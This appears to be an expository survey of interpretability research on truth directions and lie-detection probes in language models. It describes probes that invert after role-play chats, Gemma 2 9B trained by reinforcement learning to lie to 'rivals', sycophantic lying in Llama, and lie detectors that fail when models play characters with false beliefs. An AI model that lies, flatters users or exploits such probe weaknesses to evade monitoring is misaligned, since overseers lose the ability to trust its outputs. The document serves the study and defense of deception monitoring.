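With no earlier text, the direction cleanly separated true from false answers to the held-out science questions. The announcement weakened the separation, and the examples reversed it. A direction fitted the same way for ethics also reversed, and the researchers found the same pattern in Qwen3 14B.

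They did not conclude that Gemma had changed its representation of the facts, because the regression may have found a direction for the expected answer rather than the true one. In an ordinary chat these are the same, since the model has been trained to give the true answer, but they differ in the opposite-day chat. To rule out a direction for the expected answer, they refitted on the generic questions both with and without the opposite-day chat, labelling the true answers as true in both cases. Such a direction would fail on half of these examples. They used the refitted direction in their main experiments.

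### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

In one conversation, taken from earlier research, a user and a language model discuss whether the model is conscious. In another, a model first describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers presented each one as if it were Gemma's own chat and tested the questions at successive points.

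The refitted direction still inverted. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions on the conversation's topic but had stayed roughly stable for generic questions. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite day | After consciousness chat | After chakras chat |
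|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

After the conversation about chakras, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly, and the direction tended to score those wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. This is the worst case for a lie detector, and testing the detector on general facts in the same chat would not have revealed it.

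The consciousness result is harder to interpret because people disagree about the factual answers to some questions about a model's experience. The researchers included more dramatic conversations, such as the one about chakras, partly because the right answers should be less ambiguous. In the consciousness chat, the scores of both true and false answers also shifted somewhat towards "not factual", which the margin doesn't show.

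The inversion appeared at about layer 24, where factuality first became readable, and persisted through the later layers, so it does not seem to come from an unlucky choice of layer. The choice may partly explain why the generic facts stayed stable, since the researchers picked the layer partly by how well it separated generic questions inside the test conversations. Contrast-Consistent Search, a different fitting method that looks for a truth direction without using labels, did not help. It usually did no better than chance on the topic questions after a conversation, and it sometimes failed on generic ones too.

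### Evidence for role-playing

Lampinen and colleagues think the direction changes because Gemma takes on the role the conversation suggests, rather than because its knowledge changes. The best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides, and lasting changes in knowledge would be unlikely to reverse with every message.

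The researchers also tested a late correction by adding a final exchange to the chakras chat. In it, the user says that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticizes them. After this single exchange, the margin for chakra questions recovered partly but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

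When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one, the margin changed far less than it did in the conversations. A story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed it. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed it somewhat more. This fits the role-play explanation, since telling a story about a conscious machine is different from speaking as one. But there were only two stories, so other differences between the texts could be responsible.

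The direction flipped when the researchers gave Gemma a script of the consciousness chat, and the results were similar when they repeated only the user's side and let Gemma generate the replies.

The changes seem to depend on model size. The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4B version changed little. The 4B version may be worse at using a long context, so its stability is not necessarily an advantage. Tests on Qwen3 14B did not settle whether the conversational effect occurs in other model families. The model answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly with no earlier text, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a flip.

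The researchers also tested steering, using directions fitted at the token before the answer. Pushing the activation along such a direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier text, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects with and without the conversation. One successful test in a long chat therefore does not guarantee success in another.

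These directions come from a different token, so steering along them does not test whether the original factuality direction influences Gemma's answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried few conversations and concepts, that asking a question may itself change the role, and that they did not identify the mechanism behind the flips.

### Features that refer to the current topic

A change of context may affect SAE features as well as directions fitted to labelled examples. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes one line in the activation space.

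Some pairs of features in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to track whatever topics a text contains. In one text, the first feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino, and the second on a search for a buyer. In another, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference. The researchers call such features context-binding because their meaning seems to depend on the topics of each text. A Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, responds to the same subject in every text.

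They tested this by steering:

1. Give Gemma a passage of at least 400 tokens and collect the phrases on which each feature of the pair fires.
2. Let Gemma continue the passage without steering. Ask another language model whether the continuation is closer to the first feature's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.
3. Remove the pair's directions from the activation, add one of them back at twice its earlier strength in that passage, and generate a new continuation. Repeat for the other feature.
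4. Count the cases in which steering changed the judgement from one feature to the other, and work out how many changed in the intended direction.

If steering had no effect, about half of the changes would go in the expected direction. For the clearest pairs, more than 75 percent did, and one pair in layer 13 reached 81.5 percent. The judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when it compared continuations with phrases from the same passage, and 53 to 80 percent when the phrases came from other passages.

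The steering results are good evidence that these directions affect which topic Gemma continues with. The jump in unclear cases is weaker evidence that the directions change meaning, because a continuation of a passage about casinos will usually resemble other phrases from that passage more than phrases about healthcare, whatever the feature means. Sun and colleagues also accept that a pair could represent one abstract property that is hard to describe, such as a contrast between a text's main subject and a secondary one.

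*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which the meaning only appears to change. A prompt states that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, then asks what one of them eats. Changing the question from one person to the other moves the activation along a direction that stays the same when the names change but reverses when the two facts swap places. The direction therefore distinguishes the first fact from the second. A researcher who had seen only prompts that mention Ruby first might have labelled it "Ruby" and later concluded that its meaning was unstable, but the label "first fact" applies in either order.

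### The assumption of independence in SAEs

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are poorly suited to such behaviour because of how researchers train them. The training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a penalty for each token, and no term connects one token with another. If $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the list of feature strengths at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty, minimizing this total is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any activations, that

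$$P(\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\left(-\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)\right)$$

Since the right-hand side is a product with one factor per token, the features at each token are assumed to be independent of those at every other token. The number of active features is also assumed to follow the same distribution at the start of a text as at the end.

Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a language model's activations grows as a text goes on. They also found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 percent of the variance in the activation at the next token.

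Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn against assuming that a feature keeps the same meaning throughout a context, but independence between tokens is a different assumption. For example, a "harmful request" feature that stayed active throughout a long request would violate independence but keep one meaning. The assumption of unchanging meaning comes from using one dictionary for every token and giving each feature one label. The independence assumption only biases training, so an SAE can still learn features that stay active over many tokens if they improve the reconstruction enough.

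As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part for new information. Trained on Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. The predictable part grouped a story's tokens by event, whereas ordinary SAE features mostly grouped them by word. In chats, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's.

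A representation of who is speaking could help explain flips caused by role-playing, but the experiments did not test this. The new method uses one fixed dictionary for both parts, so it does not let a direction change its meaning. Its designers describe it as an example to improve on. It still assumes that the new information at each token is independent, and early versions often failed to train properly on Llama.

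Many features keep their meaning when the context changes. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, described each concept as a pattern of positive and negative values in a layer's activations when a model read isolated words. In four language models, these patterns still detected the same concepts in running text, with an average AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96. About 42 percent of the values changed sign in context, but they were mostly small ones that the patterns did not rely on. Context can therefore change much of an activation without changing the concept that a well-chosen combination of its values indicates.

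### Whether the truth is still readable

An inverted factuality score could mean that the model no longer represents the truth, or that the probe was measuring something else from the start. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how the second can happen even when a probe performs perfectly on ordinary examples.

The experiment is a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals.

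| User | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical. A researcher who uses only allies to fit one probe for the secret bit and another for the required answer will get the same probe twice. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Further testing on allies cannot show which of the two the probe measures.

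For rivals, the columns are exact opposites, so if the probe has an AUROC of $a$ as a detector of the secret bit, it has an AUROC of $1-a$ as a detector of the required answer. A probe that tracks the required answer should therefore score very low on the secret bit, and such a score does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B on this game until it lied to rivals every time. The model had to answer with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by recognizing a particular letter. At the final layer, a probe fitted on allies averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A linear probe fitted on both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three, so the bit was still present.

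The second probe had about twice as many examples (700 instead of about 350), so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The comparison still shows that the inverted score was not a sign of missing information.

When the same research refitted a probe for each context and compared the results, much of the apparent change in the model came from the fitting. With 14 different system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, fitted on a fifteenth prompt and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both were perfect on allies.

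The AUROC of 1.000 should not be generalized too far. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, a probe fitted on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which suggests that it was reading a computed result. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, and a probe from the original game, applied unchanged to the new one, had an AUROC as low as 0.282.

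Reading the bit with a probe also does not show that the model uses it. Steering the always-lying Gemma along the successful probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In practice, a developer needs labelled examples of the model lying to fit such a probe, and these may not exist until someone has caught it lying.

### Applying the reply to conversations

Lampinen and colleagues had already used much the same remedy. They added opposite-day examples, which separated the truth from the answer the model was expected to give, yet the direction still inverted in conversations. Simple aliasing between those two labels therefore cannot fully explain their result.

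The fitting examples may also have failed to separate what is true from what the current character believes. The character Gemma plays in an ordinary chat knows the true answers, and the one it plays on opposite day presumably knows them too, although it gives false ones. In the chakras conversation, these differ because the character appears to believe what it says. A direction for "true according to the current character" would therefore pass the opposite-day test and invert on chakras, as the fitted direction did. Researchers could test this hypothesis by fitting on some conversations with sincere but mistaken characters and testing on others. Lampinen and colleagues fitted only on empty and opposite-day prompts, so their results do not show whether the truth about chakras was still readable along another direction.

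Related work on deliberate lying suggests that models often represent the truth before they state a falsehood. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge statements either honestly or falsely, and fitted a separate factuality direction for each instruction at every layer. Once true and false statements had formed separate clusters, the two directions were nearly parallel, but in later layers they became perpendicular and then almost opposite. The pattern held for many of 156 differently worded system prompts, and also when the model agreed with a user's false opinion or played a salesperson with a motive to mislead.

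The late reversal may be partly another case of aliasing. Yang and colleagues kept only the trials in which the model followed the instruction, so the model always answered "true" to true statements under one instruction and "false" under the other. Near the output, a direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones could therefore be tracking the answer the model is about to give. When the researchers copied the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, both the answers and the directions changed, which suggests a common cause but does not show that the rotation causes the lie.

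If the middle layers still represent the truth in the usual way, a monitor could read those instead of the last layers. This might work for instructed lies, because in the inverted cases Jayabahu plotted, even the probes fitted only on allies were perfect at some earlier layer. It looks less promising for the conversations, where the factuality direction was inverted as soon as it could be read. The experiments used different models and tokens, so the difference needs a direct test.

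Ordinary documents can also change how a model represents truth, without any lying or role-playing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measures the difference between a model's activations for the true and false verdicts on a statement, and compares its direction with and without a relevant document. In four models, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closest in the middle ones. They differed more when the document contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. The angle never reached zero, which means little by itself because any small variation between two activations produces some angle.

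### Separate descriptions for separate regions

If a direction means different things in different contexts, researchers could describe each part of the activation space separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model that divides activations into overlapping regions. Each region $k$ has a centre $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ and a few directions of its own, the columns of $W_k$. An activation in that region is approximately

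$$\mathbf{x}\approx\boldsymbol{\mu}_k+W_k\mathbf{z}_k$$

where $\mathbf{z}_k$ gives its position along the local directions. The same global direction can therefore have one label in one region and another elsewhere.

An invented example shows why a regional method could help. Suppose that in ordinary chats, true answers lie at (4, 1) and false answers at (4, −1). In role-play, true answers lie at (−4, −1) and false answers at (−4, 1). The second number indicates the truth in both settings, but with opposite signs. No single direction and threshold can separate true from false, because the two true points and the two false points have the same average, (0, 0). A regional method can use the first number to identify the setting and then interpret the second accordingly. This was unnecessary in Jayabahu's game, because another direction gave the right answer for both kinds of user.

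Shafran and colleagues trained such models on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. They counted 96 percent of the average decomposition as interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29 percent for SAEs. The comparison favours the regional method somewhat, since it describes an activation with only two main parts, and the researchers used different tests of interpretability for the two methods. But the regions also did better on a task with a less subjective score. In Gemma, interventions that used them to isolate a city's continent succeeded 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for SAEs.

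Knowing the region was enough for facts like this. But for a signal that marks the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres lowered accuracy from 80 to 39 percent. Signals that depend on the prompt's layout, like the one that distinguished Ruby's fact from Simon's, may therefore need the local directions too.

Shafran and colleagues did not test whether regions prevent flips in conversations. Their regions often correspond to a topic or a particular word, so a "chakras" region could contain both a sceptic's claims and a believer's. Using regions would help only if the model's current role also determined the region or one of its local directions. Researchers would then need labelled true and false answers from each relevant region, including answers given in roles nobody had thought to test.

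Another option is to follow an activation through the layers instead of reading it at one. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on these paths, and it distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77 percent on system prompts not used in training, and to 68 percent when they trained the classifier on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on role-play. The paths are informative, but using them does not remove the dependence on context.

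### What an inverted direction says about the concept

If a direction's relation to truth flips between contexts, that direction does not indicate truth in every context, but the model may still represent the truth. In Jayabahu's lying Gemma, for example, one probe inverted almost completely while another read the secret bit without error. Information can therefore be present in a model even when a particular direction does not represent it consistently across contexts.

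The inverted direction may be consistent under a better label. "True according to the current character" could describe the factuality direction throughout the chakras conversation, just as "first fact" described the direction that seemed to stand for Ruby. Such a label would help explain the model, but it would not fix the lie detector, which has to detect when the character is wrong.

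## Whether one direction can track truth in every domain

Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction inverted when a conversation gave Gemma a new role. A truth direction can also fail without any earlier conversation, if the statements come from a domain not covered by the examples used to fit it. A lie detector would be much simpler to build if one direction worked in every domain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists uniformity across domains among the conditions for calling a representation a belief.

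### The negation test

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes also worked on subjects left out of training, which suggested that they detected a general signal for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B. The original datasets contained almost no negations, so they also tested the probes on negated statements they wrote, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies across three late layers.

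| Subject | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of these probes did worse than guessing. For the last column, the researchers added the test statements without the negation to the training data, along with labelled negations from the other subject. The probes still did only slightly better than chance. Herrmann and Levinstein later summarized the result as a drop in accuracy from over 80 percent to 40–60 percent once the tests included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

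The probes had apparently found something that matched truth only in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". Adding negations can rule out the first. The second is harder, because researchers can confidently label only statements whose truth is well settled, and most of those are also commonly believed.

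### A general direction that the probe missed

A few months later, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that large models do represent truth along a line. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. When fitted only on comparisons of numbers, probes of the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2 correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words.

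However, the directions for different datasets did not always agree. In the 13B model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in the 70B model they separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as how closely two things are associated, can correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. The city and country are closely associated in true statements that a city is in a country, but not in true statements that a city is not in a country.

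Such a feature can invert a probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 2 if the city and country belong together and −2 if they don't.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
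| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

If researchers fit a probe on the first two statements, they get weights proportional to (1, 2), because the association feature separates those two most strongly. The probe then gets both negated statements wrong. If they fit it on all four, the association feature cancels out and the weights are proportional to (1, 0), which work every time. The general direction existed from the start, but nothing in the plain statements favoured it. Failed transfer therefore does not prove that a general direction is missing. (Jayabahu's game, with its allies and rivals, worked in the same way.)

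Even a score far below chance may reflect only the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier that is given the words of a statement but not the model's activations. When trained on "larger than" statements, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for the 13B model got 7 percent right, much like the word classifier. The 70B probe got 55 percent right, which is better than the wording alone would allow but close to guessing.

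Whether a probe works on negated statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 4 the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated ones was about 0. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both. The early layers seem to represent something that depends on whether the statement contains "not", and a direction for truth itself emerges later. This cannot fully explain the 2023 failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of their model.

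### The case for separate truths

Other researchers concluded that models have no general direction for truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets and fitted a probe on each to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes fitted on one general-knowledge quiz also worked on the others, but those fitted on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own dataset. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found even lower similarities, mostly below 0.17, for three tasks in five models.

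Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it still did much worse than a probe fitted on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six datasets' separate probes matched the seventh dataset's own probe either. A probe fitted on all seven datasets did almost as well as the separate probes, but so did the unweighted sum of the seven separate probes.

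These experiments measured whether the model's own answer was right, which is not quite the same as whether a statement is true. A probe for the model's correctness may partly detect how hard a question is, and the signs of difficulty probably differ between biology and arithmetic.

A similar failure occurs with plain statements if checking them takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe fitted on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. So the model's activations contained information about the answer for the longer lists, but the first probe missed most of it.

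### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both sides are partly right because a model's activations contain some directions that indicate truth in every domain, some that do so in only one, and many in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with the following datasets.

| Domain | Counted as true or honest | Counted as false or dishonest |
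|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | An incorrect verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its own answer | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
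| Expectation-inverted lying | A false statement, after a request to play a dishonest person | A true statement, after the same request |

To collect cases of sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked Llama multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated the questions, adding an invented biography in which the user claims to be an expert and states a preferred answer. Llama switched to the user's answer 8.5 percent of the time. The researchers paired each switch with a version in which the same user preferred Llama's original answer.

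They averaged the activations at layer 33 over the tokens of each reply and fitted a logistic regression on each dataset. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. The probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probes fitted on lying also did poorly on truth, and the one fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. But a single probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best separate probe.

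In the expectation-inverted lying dataset, the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that detected only literal truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only whether a statement met the user's request would have an AUROC near 1. The actual AUROC of 0.55 fits neither case.

For the same reason, the joint probe cannot detect literal truth. After a request to play a dishonest person, it must score false statements above true ones. It also cannot simply detect agreement with the user, since Llama agrees with the user in both halves of each sycophancy pair. The description "what the request called for" might fit all seven datasets. A monitor based on such a direction could miss falsehoods that a user had asked for. This is a real concern, because von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many of eight earlier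 lie detectors failed when models played characters with false beliefs.

### What a joint probe can prove

The joint probe's success shows that one direction can separate the two classes in every domain tested, but not that the domains share one signal in the model. Suppose a model represents truth along a different axis in each of three domains. True statements lie at (1, 0, 0) in the first, (0, 1, 0) in the second and (0, 0, 1) in the third, and false statements lie at the opposite points. A probe for one domain gives every statement in the other two a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Yet a joint probe with the weights (1, 1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

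If researchers had left out the third domain, they would have got the weights (1, 1, 0), which cannot separate true from false in that domain. Azizian and colleagues found something similar both when they held out a dataset and when they added their probes together. Holding out a domain is also the more relevant test for a monitor, since Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

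The five kinds of truth are different, but probes fitted separately to each kind also work on the others. Separate axes could not produce that, so either the model must have a shared signal or the datasets must share an accidental cue. In every dataset except the ethical one, a language model wrote the false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe could do fairly well by detecting signs of alteration. The researchers acknowledge that such cues may exist, and a classifier given only the wording would help measure them.

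Probes fitted on more datasets often transfer better. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on a dataset of common misconceptions had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Adding training datasets raised the scores for Mistral 7B by 42 points on one test and 33 on another, but GPT-2 models gained at most about 5. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes fitted on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Probes fitted on a single dataset still usually transfer poorly, according to the review of earlier work in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026).

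### Comparing probes on the variation that matters

The claim that truth has a separate direction for each task rests partly on low cosine similarities between those directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension of the activation the same weight, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively occupied fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions can be large without affecting their scores.

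They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$, it is

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. It corrects for differences between the probes that hardly affect those scores.

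For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with a variance of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because they give the same weight to the entry that varies most.

Across pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis similarity linearly predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), reports an R² of at least 0.93 for Mahalanobis similarity across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of them unrelated to truth. The R² for ordinary cosine similarity was as low as 0.06.

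They also explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \cos_{\Sigma}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second formula assumes that the best probe for the test domain separates the classes very well. At $s = 0$, the AUROC is 0.5 and the similarity is 0. At $s = 1$ they are 0.76 and 0.45, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, and the two effects largely cancel.

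The fit is less impressive as a forecast because calculating the similarity requires a probe fitted on labelled examples from the test domain, and a researcher with those examples could measure the AUROC directly. The relationship is also unsurprising, since a probe should do well if its scores correlate with those of a nearly perfect probe. The linear fit was worse for probes based on the difference between averages (R² of 0.79) and in simulations where one class was rare (0.84).

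The result weakens one argument for separate truth directions, since a low ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence of how they will perform on each other's data. It does not affect the other argument, because Azizian and colleagues measured poor transfer directly, and those scores do not depend on the choice of similarity measure.

### Erasing the shared directions

Good transfer doesn't rule out directions that work in only one domain. If a model has both a general signal and a specific one for fiction, a probe fitted on fiction may rely on the general signal and work everywhere. To find the specific one, Ying and colleagues removed the general directions first:

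1. Fit a probe on all domains together, and scale its direction $\mathbf{v}$ to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by replacing $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x}-(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$.
3. Repeat to obtain several general directions, each perpendicular to the others, and then do the same for groups of similar domains.
4. Fit a new probe on each domain separately, using what is left of the activations.

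The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on an existing test about insider trading. The later general directions also did well across domains. After the researchers removed these directions, most of the new probes were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer read a chosen concept from them. The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time and fitted new probes. The new probes for the erased kind did no better than chance, while those for the other kinds remained almost perfect in their own domains. If the five kinds of truth had shared a single direction and nothing else, erasing one kind would have reduced all the new probes to chance. Some of the new probes still worked in certain other domains but not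 in the rest, which suggests that there are also directions shared by only a few domains.

These are the best reasons to accept a spectrum, but the narrowest directions may not represent truth. With thousands of dimensions and about 1,200 examples in most of the datasets, a probe might fit a quirk in how the false claims about fiction were worded. It would then do well on other claims from the same dataset and perform at chance elsewhere, as would a direction for fictional truth.

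### The effect of post-training

The distance between sycophantic lying and other falsehoods may come partly from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 in the main experiment probably because these probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. The drop also appeared in two Qwen models, but only with the stronger penalty.

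The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The experiment compared models before and after post-training but did not alter the directions, so it cannot show whether the change causes sycophancy. It does show that training a model further can change how well a probe transfers.

### Steering with general and specific directions

A direction that separates true statements from false ones in many domains might still have little effect on what the model writes. Marks and Tegmark found early signs of this when they tried to make LLaMA-2 treat false statements about Spanish words as true by adding truth directions to its activations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepted the false statements as confidently as true ones.

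In the 13B model, a direction fitted only on "larger than" statements had a steering score of 0.71. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on the Spanish words but lowered its steering score to 0.26. A direction for likely rather than true text had a steering score of 0.70, although it did worse than chance at detecting truth on some other datasets. But accuracy and steering did not always diverge. In the 70B model, the directions fitted with and without "smaller than" statements had almost the same steering score, and adding negated statements to the city data improved steering in both models.

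Ying and colleagues compared general and specific directions more directly, using Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

$$\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question. A positive change means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly. Steering along the 14 domain-specific directions changed this difference by +0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction changed it by −0.07. The ratio between the two probabilities therefore rose by about 5 percent in the first case and fell by about 7 percent in the second. The effective specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

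The effects were small and did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. They were largest on questions where Llama already strongly favoured the correct answer. The specific directions also had an advantage, because many of them came from datasets of facts like those in the test. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lying, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A test on sycophantic answers might have ranked the directions differently.

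Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the answer. The invented probe with weights (1, 1, 1) would be an example, since it detects truth in all three domains even if the model never uses that sum. The direction that is most consistent across domains therefore may not be the one the model uses to produce its answers.

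## What a feature needs besides a consistent response to represent a concept

Ying and colleagues' general truth direction separated true from false in every domain they tested, but steering along it had little effect on Llama's answers. Whether such a direction represents truth depends on what a feature needs to represent a concept. The simplest criterion is that a feature represents a concept if and only if it responds to that concept and nothing else across varied inputs. This makes consistency both sufficient and necessary for representation, and there are separate arguments against each claim.

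### Correlates that pass every test

The argument against sufficiency has three premises:

1. For any set of test inputs, some other property is present in exactly the same inputs as the concept.
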